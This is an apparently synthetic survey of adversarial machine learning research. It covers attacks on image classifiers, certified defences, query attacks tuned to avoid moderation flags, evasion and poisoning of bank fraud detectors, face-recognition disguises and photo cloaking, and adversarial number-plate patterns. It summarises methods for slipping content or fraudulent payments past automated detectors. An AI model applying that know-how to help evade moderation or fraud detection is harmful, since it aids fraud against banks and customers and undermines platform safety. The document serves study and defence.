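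"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes attacks on seven defences that relied on obscuring the gradients attackers use to craft adversarial inputs. The attacks broke six of the defences completely and one partly. Without adversarial training, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obscured gradients, kept 47%.

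Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, which means the white-box attack must be malfunctioning, because it uses strictly more information. Another is an attack that fails on some images even when it may change them without limit. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass it and still be weak.

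By 2020, researchers routinely tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Inventors have a reason to stop attacking a defence once the results look good, so a high score from their own tests is weak evidence that the defence works.

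### A guaranteed radius

One way out of this cycle is to prove that no attack up to a certain size can work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this by adding random noise to many copies of an input, classifying each copy and choosing the most common label. A small change to the input barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the chosen label when that label has a clear majority.

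Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, *p*_A the share of copies that get the most common verdict, and *p*_B the share that get the runner-up. The verdict then cannot change within a radius of

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, this simplifies to *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). If *σ* is 0.5 and 90% of copies get the same verdict, the radius is 0.64. If 99% do, it is 1.16.

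The guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack, and Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares alone. In practice the operator has to estimate the shares by running the classifier many times, so there is a small chance of error. Their results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, were:

| Radius | Correct under any change within the radius | Correct on unaltered images |
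|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, the undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used got 78% of ImageNet photographs right.

These radii are small. Cohen and colleagues measure a change by squaring the change in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in 1,000 pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Changing all of them by a single level, which nobody would notice, produces a change of about 1.5 by this measure. Changing them all by 8 levels produces about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

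An attacker can also go outside the certified radius while keeping the picture recognisable. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack designed to break certified defences. Such attacks show that the certificate covers only part of what an evader might do, though they don't disprove the theorem. Adding this kind of noise to text isn't straightforward either, for the same reason that making small changes to words isn't.

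### The best defended models in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests models with a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. Because this set can overstate a model's robustness, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. One defence from 2021 kept 71.28% accuracy against the standard set, but only 64.20% once researchers added a transfer attack from the model the defence was built on.

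The table shows RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, for attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that an attack could make the model misclassify.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% |
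| Best in the ranking | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| A provably robust model | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27% |

The best model loses only 1.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, compared with 7.6 for the model by Mądry and colleagues. It was produced by adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images, for a task that originally had 50,000 training images. It dates from 2024, and no model had surpassed it by April 2026. Accuracy under attack on this benchmark has risen by almost 30 points since the work of Mądry and colleagues. Carlini's complaint that researchers "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere", which Altinisik and colleagues quote, is therefore too harsh for this benchmark.

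Still, an attack that people would hardly notice causes errors on about one in five images that would otherwise be classified correctly, on a task far simpler than content moderation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model in RobustBench has an accuracy of 75.22% without an attack and only 42.66% under attack.

A loss of 1.1 points also doesn't show how much the defence would worsen a platform's moderation, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, while violating posts are rare. An operator that can tolerate one wrong flag per 11,000 innocent posts, as in the earlier example, would need to know how many of the extra errors fall on innocent posts, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

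### When the attacker has to guess the model

These benchmarks assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini said that someone attacking a real content filter would instead have limited queries and would not know the model or how the image is processed.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training is worthwhile when the attacker has to guess how the target model was built. For each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they trained models on images from two search engines, with three network designs and four class balances. They compared ordinary training with nine kinds of adversarial training, using 13 attacks and about 130,000 evaluations.

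In 20.53% of the comparisons, adversarial training made the model more vulnerable than ordinary training did. The attack success rate in those cases rose by an average of about 36% of its original value. However, 73% of these failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. A rise from 4% to 5.4%, for example, is a 36% increase, but few operators would be concerned about a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

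Failures were more common when the attacker guessed wrong about the target's data source, network design and class balance. Cases where all three differed from the target's made up 28.7% of failures, and cases where all three matched made up 1.6%. Much of that gap exists because there are six times as many ways for all three to differ as for all three to match. After correcting for this, and assuming that every comparison counts equally, adversarial training backfired in roughly 24% of fully mismatched cases and 8% of fully matched ones.

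Adversarial training usually helped against strong attacks. The most effective kind, which generated new and stronger examples throughout training, often stopped more than 60% of the strong attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also did the most harm when it backfired. Most kinds had almost no effect on performance on ordinary inputs, unlike the training used for the early models in the RobustBench ranking.

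These results may overstate how well the defence works, because Marchiori and colleagues calculated their gradient attacks on undefended models, even in the fully matched cases. An adaptive attacker would train a defended substitute model and calculate the attack on that. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) extends this kind of test to deepfake detectors. An operator worried mainly about crude or badly matched attacks has less reason to use adversarial training than the RobustBench scores suggest, because those attacks often fail even without it.

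### Counting the queries that get flagged

Query attacks avoid the guesswork, but each query to a moderated platform is also an attempt to post something. An innocent-looking picture passes without trouble. A flagged one can lead to a warning, a suspension or the loss of the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

*Q*_total *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged *c*_flagged,

where *Q*_total is the number of queries, *Q*_flagged is how many of them the classifier flags, *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the much larger cost of a flagged one. Earlier researchers had tried to minimise only the total. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran six such attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original class as forbidden, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

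This is because these attacks often search for the point where the classifier's decision changes by repeatedly halving the distance, and about half of those tests get flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with plenty of eggs can start in the middle of the building, but someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. Their attacks similarly start from the permitted side, which takes more queries but gets fewer of them flagged.

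They tested this on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. Their version needed a median of 79 flagged queries per picture, compared with 172 for the attack it was based on. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures kept their sexual content. The detector was harder to fool than the laboratory models, presumably because image files store only whole brightness levels, while the published attacks rely on much finer adjustments.

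The detector's provider didn't punish flagged queries, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated how many accounts an attacker would need on a platform that did. Meta's published policy at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flagged queries per account, the attacker would need about 12 accounts per picture instead of 25.

Avoiding flagged queries can also require too many ordinary ones. In one ImageNet test, the most cautious attack reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but increased ordinary queries from about 800 to more than a million. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the cautious attack costs almost twice as much as the original. If the ratio is 10,000, it costs about a quarter less. Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the true ratio on large platforms is between those two figures, so it is unclear whether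 the cautious attack would be cheaper. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises such attacks for ignoring the cost of the extra queries and seeks a better balance between flagged and ordinary queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) raises the more basic problem that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert an operator.

A query attack sends many slightly different versions of one picture, so operators can also detect it by comparing each new query with earlier ones and looking for too many near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two detectors that monitor series of queries, but did not design their attacks to evade them. An attack that sends a million near-copies to avoid a few hundred flags would probably be easier to catch this way. Innocent users also send near-copies, such as versions of a popular meme, so the detector needs its own threshold and will sometimes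 flag innocent users and miss attacks. It offers no protection against transfer attacks, in which the operator receives only the finished picture.

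## Laboratory experiments on fraud detectors

A fraudster usually can't test a bank's fraud detector without attempting a real theft, and if the detector flags the payment, the bank can block the card or freeze the account. An attack that needs dozens of flagged queries to disguise one picture from an image classifier would use up many stolen cards if used on payments.

### What a fraudster can change

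Someone who alters a digital picture can change every pixel, but someone who pays from another person's account can't directly set every feature the bank uses. They choose the amount, the time and the merchant or recipient, while the bank calculates many other features from the customer's history, such as total spending over the past month. Carminati, Santini and colleagues point out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that this hinders the standard attacks, which calculate an ideal value for each feature, because there may be no payment that produces all those values together. For example, a single payment of €500 can't leave the day's total at €200.

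In another experiment, the attacker was assumed to be an insider who could feed feature values straight into the bank's system. Two of the three standard attack methods tested fooled the model more than 98% of the time, but only about 16% of the altered payments also fooled another model.

An altered picture usually has to look right to a person, but Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraudulent payment does not have to, because bank staff look at only a few suspicious payments. The payment can be as odd as the fraudster likes if the detector's score for it stays below the threshold.

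The threshold above which a detector flags a payment is often very low, because fraud is rare and detectors learn to give almost every payment a low score. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tested three standard attacks on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 risky ones as fraud. The attacks failed on all 82 applications that the model had correctly flagged, because they were set for a threshold of 0.5 and stopped too early. Once the researchers supplied the real threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, even when impossible values and changes to four fields that an applicant can't edit were ruled out.

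These conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who could query the model freely. The model was also weak, and more than half of the applications it flagged were good ones. Cartella and colleagues then used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered frauds and tested them on an unnamed commercial system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than before, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. Even that rate might satisfy a criminal who can submit many frauds.

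### Real payments with invented frauds

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) reports that few studies had examined attacks on fraud detectors, and that confidentiality keeps researchers from sharing results. Because banks rarely share their records, many experiments use public or synthetic data.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues used real records of 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers of a banking group. The records contained no frauds, so the researchers created artificial ones with the help of banking experts. They trained five detectors on the combined data and also tested Banksealer, a system the bank was using.

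Their attacker controls the victim's account, has seen a month of the victim's transfers and has an older set of bank records. The attacker trains a substitute detector on those records and sends only the payments that the substitute accepts. The table shows the most lucrative of three plans, in which the attacker tries to take five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, or €24 million in total. The first three columns of figures are for an attacker who knows nothing about the bank's detector, and the last is for one who knows everything about it and avoids every flag.

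| Detector | Payments accepted | Victims with a flagged payment | Stolen without knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| Banksealer | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |
| Active learning | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| XGBoost | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Neural network | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |

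A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, while XGBoost builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, much like the early spam filters. The active-learning detector combines a random forest with feedback from analysts.

Partial knowledge of the detector hardly helped the attacker. Against the neural network, 85–89% of the attacker's payments got through when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 85–93% when the attacker knew how the bank calculated its features. With full knowledge, the attacker stayed hidden but stole less against three of the six detectors.

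The researchers probably got this odd result because they counted the money from every accepted payment, even if the detector had flagged another payment from the same account. A bank that froze the account at the first flag would lose less to the careless attacker, and the same amount to the one who was never flagged. Carminati, Santini and colleagues doubt that many criminals could obtain the bank records this attack needs.

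### Stealing less to stay hidden

Suppose a customer normally makes payments of about €100, and the bank freezes the account as soon as it flags one. A thief who makes larger payments gets more from each but is more likely to lose the account. If each payment is for *a* euros and has a chance *q* of a flag, the thief keeps the *k*th payment only if the detector accepts all of the first *k*. The average sum stolen in *n* payments is therefore

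*a*[(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

With some invented chances of detection, the results are:

| Size of each payment | Chance of a flag per payment | Chance of a flag within ten payments | Average stolen in ten payments | Average stolen in 100 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 60% | over 99% | €1,333 | €1,333 |
| €500 | 20% | 89% | €1,785 | €2,000 |
| €100 | 2% | 18% | €896 | €4,250 |

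Without a detector, ten payments of €2,000 would bring in €20,000. By imitating the customer, the thief cuts the chance of detection within ten payments from near certainty to 18%, but steals a third less than with the largest payments. So a detector can catch fewer thieves and still save the bank money, because thieves have to steal in small amounts to avoid it. If the thief has time for 100 payments, this stops being true and imitation becomes the most profitable choice.

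An earlier test of Banksealer shows a similar tradeoff. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, by Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), the attacker knew how the system works and what transfers customers had made in the past. The attacker calculated which payments would bring in the most money while keeping each customer's risk score and monthly activity close to normal. An attacker who made only 1% of these payments, to be harder to find, stole about a hundredth as much.

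In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated two months of attacks on thirty customers of an Italian bank. The simulation included account freezes, so any flagged fraud ended the theft from that customer. Greedy attackers raised the amounts quickly, cautious ones slowly, and medium ones at a rate in between. The table shows how much attackers who knew nothing about the detector took from all thirty customers, and how often each detector flagged legitimate transfers.

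| Detector | Legitimate transfers flagged | Greedy | Medium | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €63,000 | €49,000 | €47,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €65,000 | €57,000 | €42,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €265,000 | €149,000 | €147,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €239,000 | €300,000 | €231,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €273,000 | €309,000 | €218,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €350,000 | €335,000 | €187,000 |

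The cautious attacker stole the least against every detector, and the medium one did best against two of them. Caution delayed detection but did little to prevent it. Against the random forest, the bank typically detected the cautious attacker's fraud on day 16 instead of day 10, but it still caught the fraud against 89% of the victims, compared with 91% for the greedy attacker.

A greedy attacker who knew everything about the random forest was never flagged and stole €347,000, more than five times as much as one who knew nothing. Full knowledge helped this much here because avoiding the first flag matters much more when that flag closes the account.

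The two detectors that lost the least money also flagged the most legitimate transfers, so they may have lost less partly because they flag transfers more readily. That can't fully explain the random forest's low losses. In the experiment by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, every detector flagged 1% of payments. Against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, the random forest still lost the least under the most lucrative plan, and only the active-learning detector lost less under the other two.

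Paladini and colleagues assume that only the detector can stop the thief. The highest total in the table is about €12,000 per victim. Many people would notice that much missing and call the bank well before two months had passed, so the real losses would probably be smaller.

### Learning from blocked cards

Lunghi and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that most fraudsters know a customer's payment history, since stealing or cloning a card is much easier than infecting someone's device to watch their payments. Their attacker starts without any payment data and uses reinforcement learning, which is automated trial and error with a reward for success. It chooses some features of each payment, sees whether the bank accepts the payment, and adjusts the next one.

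The first test used synthetic payments. When the attacker could neither see nor control the features based on customer and payment-terminal histories, a neural network accepted 80% of the first 300 frauds and 97% of the first 4,000. A random forest accepted only 24% and 28%, respectively. It had already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker gained little by learning.

If the attacker loses a card each time a payment is flagged, the first 300 attempts would use up about 60 cards against the neural network and 228 against the random forest, a rate at which few thieves would keep experimenting.

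The random forest did worse on a public set of real card payments from 2013. Even when the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, it accepted 46% of the first 300 frauds and 64% of the first 4,000. The data's publishers had disguised the meaning of most features, so Lunghi and colleagues chose the attacker's features at random. A real fraudster might control features that are more informative, or less.

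The researchers also balanced the data between fraudulent and legitimate payments, so the results are a poor guide to how many honest customers such a detector would flag. The attacker earned the same reward for any accepted payment, whether it was for €5 or €500, so a 97% success rate could bring in very little money.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

One possible defence is to rely on features that fraudsters can't alter. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by locking such features during attacks on neural networks. The number of valid attacks fell from an average of 93.7 to 4.3 on online-payment data, but rose from 2,071 to 2,832 on loan data.

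The rise occurred because the lock made all the altered loan records valid, whereas about a quarter of them broke some rule for valid records without it. The attack changed about 2,830 verdicts with or without the lock because the model relied heavily on information that borrowers report themselves. Locking features protects a bank only if those features include the detector's most useful evidence. The counts of changed verdicts include good records that the attack made look bad, so they overstate the number of successful frauds.

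A customer's history is hard for a thief to alter, but new customers have little of it. Carminati, Polino and colleagues measured how this lack of history affects manual review, using the attacker who made only 1% of the possible payments. Reviewing the riskiest 5% of transfers caught every fraud against customers with enough history. When the test included customers with little history, the same amount of review caught only 30–43% of frauds.

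To catch all the frauds in that larger group, staff had to review 11% of transfers, including roughly 32 legitimate ones for each fraud. The bank's analysts could handle only 1–5% of transfers. A bank could also delay unusual payments until the customer confirms them, but these experiments didn't test that.

Retraining a detector to catch new kinds of fraud depends on correct labels. A bank may learn that it missed a fraud only when the customer complains, and until then its records show the payment as legitimate. Paladini and colleagues used this delay to turn evasion into poisoning. Each accepted fraud entered the training data as a legitimate transfer, which made later and larger frauds look more normal. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference.

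The researchers' own defence was a form of adversarial training. They altered legitimate transfers to resemble the frauds an attacker might attempt, then added the ones the detector missed to its training data, labelled as fraud. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this usually cut the average amount stolen by 32–96%, though the active-learning detector improved less and sometimes got worse.

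The defence also increased false positives by 13–83%, depending on the detector. A detector that flagged 5% of legitimate transfers would then flag between 5.7% and 9.1% of them. Even before the defence was added, at most about one flag in five was correct.

Zeng and colleagues also found adversarial training useful. They scored how well a detector ranks bad records above good ones, with 1 as a perfect score. On the loan data, an attack reduced the score from 0.308 to 0.105, and adversarial training raised it to 0.316. The gains were smaller on two payment datasets. A simpler defence, which pulled extreme values back into a normal range, didn't help on any of the four datasets and made some results worse.

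Adversarial training depends on guessing what fraudsters will do. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) describes training against simulated criminals who reroute illicit payments through one another's accounts. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a method that infers fraudsters' goals from payments they actually made, then generates new sequences of fraud to train detectors. In tests at the payment company Ant International, this method improved detectors more than earlier ways of generating frauds did, and an evaluation in the company's live system also found it effective.

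## Experiments with face disguises, altered photos and number plates

Someone who walks past a police camera in heavy make-up usually finds out whether the software recognised them only if an officer stops them, whereas a fraudster learns whether the bank accepted a payment. Most of what is known about beating such cameras therefore comes from researchers and artists who ran the recognition software themselves.

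### How software compares faces

Face recognition starts with a detector, which finds the faces in an image. A neural network then converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The list typically has 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, according to *CV Dazzle* by Adam Harvey, an artist who designs camouflage against cameras. Designers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce similar vectors, even if the lighting or expression differs.

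A common measure of the similarity between vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Other systems use the straight-line distance |*u* − *v*|. If every vector has length 1, the two measures rank matches identically, because |*u* − *v*|² = 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*). A cosine of 0.6, for example, corresponds to a distance of about 0.89.

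The simplest way to identify the person in a new picture is to find the labelled photo whose vector is closest and return its name. A watchlist system, such as the Metropolitan Police's, also needs a threshold for how close a match must be, since most passers-by should not match anyone on the list.

A disguise changes the vector of the new picture, or stops the detector from finding a face. Altering photos before posting them changes the vectors that the new picture is compared with. This is a form of poisoning, and it can help only if the operator collects its labelled photos from the web, rather than using, for example, pictures that the police took themselves.

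### Disguises worn in front of a camera

Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 for his master's thesis at New York University. It used make-up and hairstyles to defeat the Viola-Jones detector, then the standard way to find faces. The detector looked for an expected arrangement of light and dark areas, and if it found no face, the recognition stage had no face to analyse. Harvey tested five designs against four versions of the detector, and the designs prevented detection in 19 of the 20 combinations.

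These were still photographs with the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change the results. The bigger problem is that the five looks were designed against Viola-Jones, which security systems dropped between about 2013 and 2016. Harvey has advised against wearing them since 2016. He attributes reports that CV Dazzle "doesn't work" to people trying an old pattern against a new algorithm. In 2020 he presented two new looks for neural networks, but his table of results covers only the first five. He also designed HyperFace, a textile pattern full of decoy faces for Viola-Jones, and he thinks it is no longer useful as camouflage either.

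A disguise can instead interfere with the recognition stage. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames that made neural networks mistake the wearer for someone else. They calculated the patterns for particular networks, so this was a physical version of the white-box attacks on digital images. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) describes a poisoning experiment in which Chen and colleagues altered a few training photos so that a model learned to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person. This method requires access to the training data, which few people passing a camera have.

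The pandemic prompted the largest tests of covered faces. In July 2020, NIST reported on 89 commercial algorithms developed before the pandemic. NIST digitally added masks to photographs, varying their colour, shape and nose coverage, and had the algorithms compare these images with unmasked portraits of the same people. Even the best algorithms failed to match between 5% and 50% of the masked faces.

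A number of vendors appear to have adapted to masks within months. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, tested algorithms that NIST had received after the pandemic began. Error rates were about a quarter lower on average, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. For example, a system that used to miss 20% of masked faces would now miss 15%. Ngan and colleagues saw evidence that developers had adapted, though they did not know which algorithms had been designed with masks in mind.

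Both rounds tested one-to-one matching, checking whether two pictures show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it with their face. Searching a watchlist is harder because every extra name adds another chance of a false match. The masks were also drawn onto the photos, and the people pictured were not trying to hide.

Masks and printed patterns probably differ in how well they hold up against newer algorithms. A mask hides the nose and mouth, so even a better algorithm has to work from the rest of the face. A pattern exploits how one model works, so it can stop working completely when the operator installs another, as happened with CV Dazzle's first five looks. Make-up and patterned clothing may still affect some current systems, but Harvey's results don't show that they do, and a wearer would need to know which system a camera uses.

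### Altering photos before posting them

Shan and colleagues (2020) introduced *Fawkes*, a free program that makes small changes to a person's photos before they post them. It picks a target whose features are very different from the user's and shifts the photo's features towards that target, while the picture looks almost the same to people. They reported more than 95% protection regardless of how the recognition company trained its model, and 100% against the commercial services they tried. People had downloaded the program 500,000 times by April 2021.

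In *LowKey* (2021), Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues presented a web tool that they said cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face recognition to below 1%. They added that it does not always protect users and that a specially built system might get round it.

A simplified example shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose each photo's vector is a single number, near 0 for ordinary photos of Ann and near 4 for those of Beth. Ann alters every photo she posts so that its number is near 10. A shop camera then takes a picture of Ann, and its number is 0.5. The closest labelled photo is one of Beth's, so the system names Beth. But if a friend has posted one unaltered photo of Ann, with the number 1, that becomes the closest labelled photo and the system identifies Ann correctly.

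In this example, protecting Ann puts Beth at risk. A high protection rate in such an experiment means that the system usually returned a wrong name, and in real use the police could stop the person with that name. A threshold would prevent some of these false matches.

Ann also doesn't know which network the operator uses, so Fawkes and LowKey calculate their changes on known networks and rely on transfer to the operator's. In another laboratory test, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that altered photos cut recognition of the protected people to 8%, half the rate with an earlier method. The researchers calculated these changes with a network already trained for the face collection they tested on, so they had much less to guess than Ann would.

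Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) retested both tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, treating 70% of each person's pictures as posted online and the rest as new pictures to identify. In each experiment, they altered all of one celebrity's posted pictures at the tool's strongest setting. They repeated each experiment with 20 different celebrities and averaged the results.

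Against WebFace, an older recognition network, the tools did work. The system got 55–77% of the protected people's new pictures wrong, compared with 8% for everyone else. The results for other networks were much less even:

| Recognition network | Fawkes, 2020 version | Fawkes, 2021 version | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
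| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace, published March 2021 | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| WebFace, retrained on altered photos | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The 2020 version of Fawkes protected people only against the network it had used to calculate its changes. In April 2021, its developers released a major update that targeted Celeb1M and raised that network's error rate to 100%. The update still failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no working face recognition system built on it, so its row shows what a future system might do.

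For the last row, the researchers ran the tools on photos of half the celebrities and trained the network to give altered and unaltered photos of the same person similar vectors. The network then recognised protected people as well as anyone else. The researchers needed no inside knowledge of the tools, because anyone can use them. They also trained a separate classifier to detect altered photos, and it was about 99.8% accurate on people who weren't in its training data. An operator could use such a classifier to discard altered photos or identify people trying to hide.

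### Why the recogniser moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider these failures unavoidable because the user has to act first. The user must alter a photo before posting it, and can't change any copy a company has made. The company can keep that copy for years and try every new network on it, and needs only one that works. A face changes slowly enough for a photo taken at 20 to identify the same person at 30.

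So the alteration has to work against every network built during that time. If, for illustration, each year brought a 30% chance of a network that defeats it, the protection would have a 17% chance of lasting five years and a 3% chance of lasting ten.

The company doesn't even have to know that anyone is altering photos. In a separate test with ordinary photographs, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues calculated changes that fooled the leading image classifiers of 2015. These changes worked well on other classifiers of that period but hardly at all on later ones. The later classifiers were still vulnerable to other adversarial examples, as is CLIP. A new tool could target CLIP successfully, but it could not alter the photos that companies had already collected.

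This is why updating a tool doesn't restore the protection. When half of a person's photos were altered with the 2020 version of Fawkes and half with the 2021 version, Celeb1M misidentified only 6% of new pictures, although the newer version alone had defeated it completely. A company could also discard everything posted after the first of these tools appeared and rely on older photos, so no alteration can help most people who already had photos online by then.

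A company may be able to overcome altered photos without making its system worse for everyone else, which would give it less reason to tolerate a few protected users. Adversarially trained models in earlier experiments often lost accuracy on ordinary images, but they had to withstand attacks that adapt to them, whereas here the alteration is already fixed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also avoided the loss by using two networks. MagFace, which identified the right person 96.6% of the time, processed every picture first, and a more robust network took over when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures needed both networks, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

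The argument is convincing for someone who wants to stay unrecognisable for years. It is weaker for someone who has no earlier photos online and is worried about the next few months, since a company may not have a better network by then. A tool could also give each user a secret random alteration, which might stop a company from training on examples of it. Nobody had built such a tool when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues were writing, and they point out that it would still fail against a company that waits for a better network. They worry most about people who would never have posted photos without a tool they trusted.

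For disguises, the order is reversed, because the operator installs a system before the wearer chooses a disguise. The wearer can study the system and adapt to it, as in the adaptive attacks that defeated so many published defences. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore think that disguises favour the wearer. However, this assumes that the operator analyses the footage only once. If the operator keeps the footage, the disguise in it is as fixed as a posted photo, and the operator can search the recording later with a better network.

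### From laboratory photos to street cameras

The celebrity pictures in the retest were already cropped and aligned, and each one showed a known person. A street camera films people from above, in motion and in changing light. These conditions make recognition harder, with or without a disguise. They can also make the disguise less effective, because a pattern that works from the front may not work from the side.

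A camera also captures many frames of a person walking past, and the software can identify them from a single good view. An error rate per photograph therefore overstates how often a disguise would work on a passer-by. The retest can overstate protection too, because it counted a protected person as safe whenever the top match was wrong. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that police searching for a suspect might accept a list of 50 candidates for a detective to check by eye.

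Laboratory tests measure only how the software responds. A painted face may well draw the attention of an officer standing next to the camera, even if it defeats the software.

### Number plates

The United States has more than 130,000 automated plate readers on its streets, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock, cited in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The software first finds the plate and then reads its characters, so an attack can target either step. Plates are easier to study than faces because each plate has one correct reading and its characters stay the same, while facial expressions change.

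In 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, demonstrated patterns that made plate-reading software misread a number plate or fail to find it. People could still read the plate, according to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S.* The article gives no success rate.

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a printed attachment that leaves the plate uncovered. They photographed one car from a range of distances and angles. The attachment reduced the number of correct readings by 60% in full sun and by 49% over all conditions, but increased it by 35% at night with a camera flash. The reflective plate stood out brightly in the flash, and the attachment seems to have helped the software find it.

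A second version was designed to make the software read one particular wrong number. This worked in about 14% of pictures overall. The rate is low, but a misreading of this kind could send the police after another driver.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy had full knowledge of the software, which was open source, and designed the attack for one car and one plate. They do not claim that it would work on others. They took their pictures with a phone and a drone, and left infrared cameras for later research. They used commercial AI models to write all of their code, which suggests that the attack no longer needs much expertise, although it still requires a copy of the target model.

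Even if an attack halves the share of plates that cameras read correctly, a driver who passes several cameras is likely to have their plate read. Suppose a camera normally reads 80% of plates and an attack reduces this to 40%. A car that passes five of these cameras has a 92% chance that at least one reads its plate, if their errors are independent. The chance would be lower if all five ran the same software in the same light, because they would tend to fail together.

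Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that the cameras also record a car's make, model, colour and any alterations. If a green pickup with a dented door has an unreadable plate, the police can still look for it by that description.

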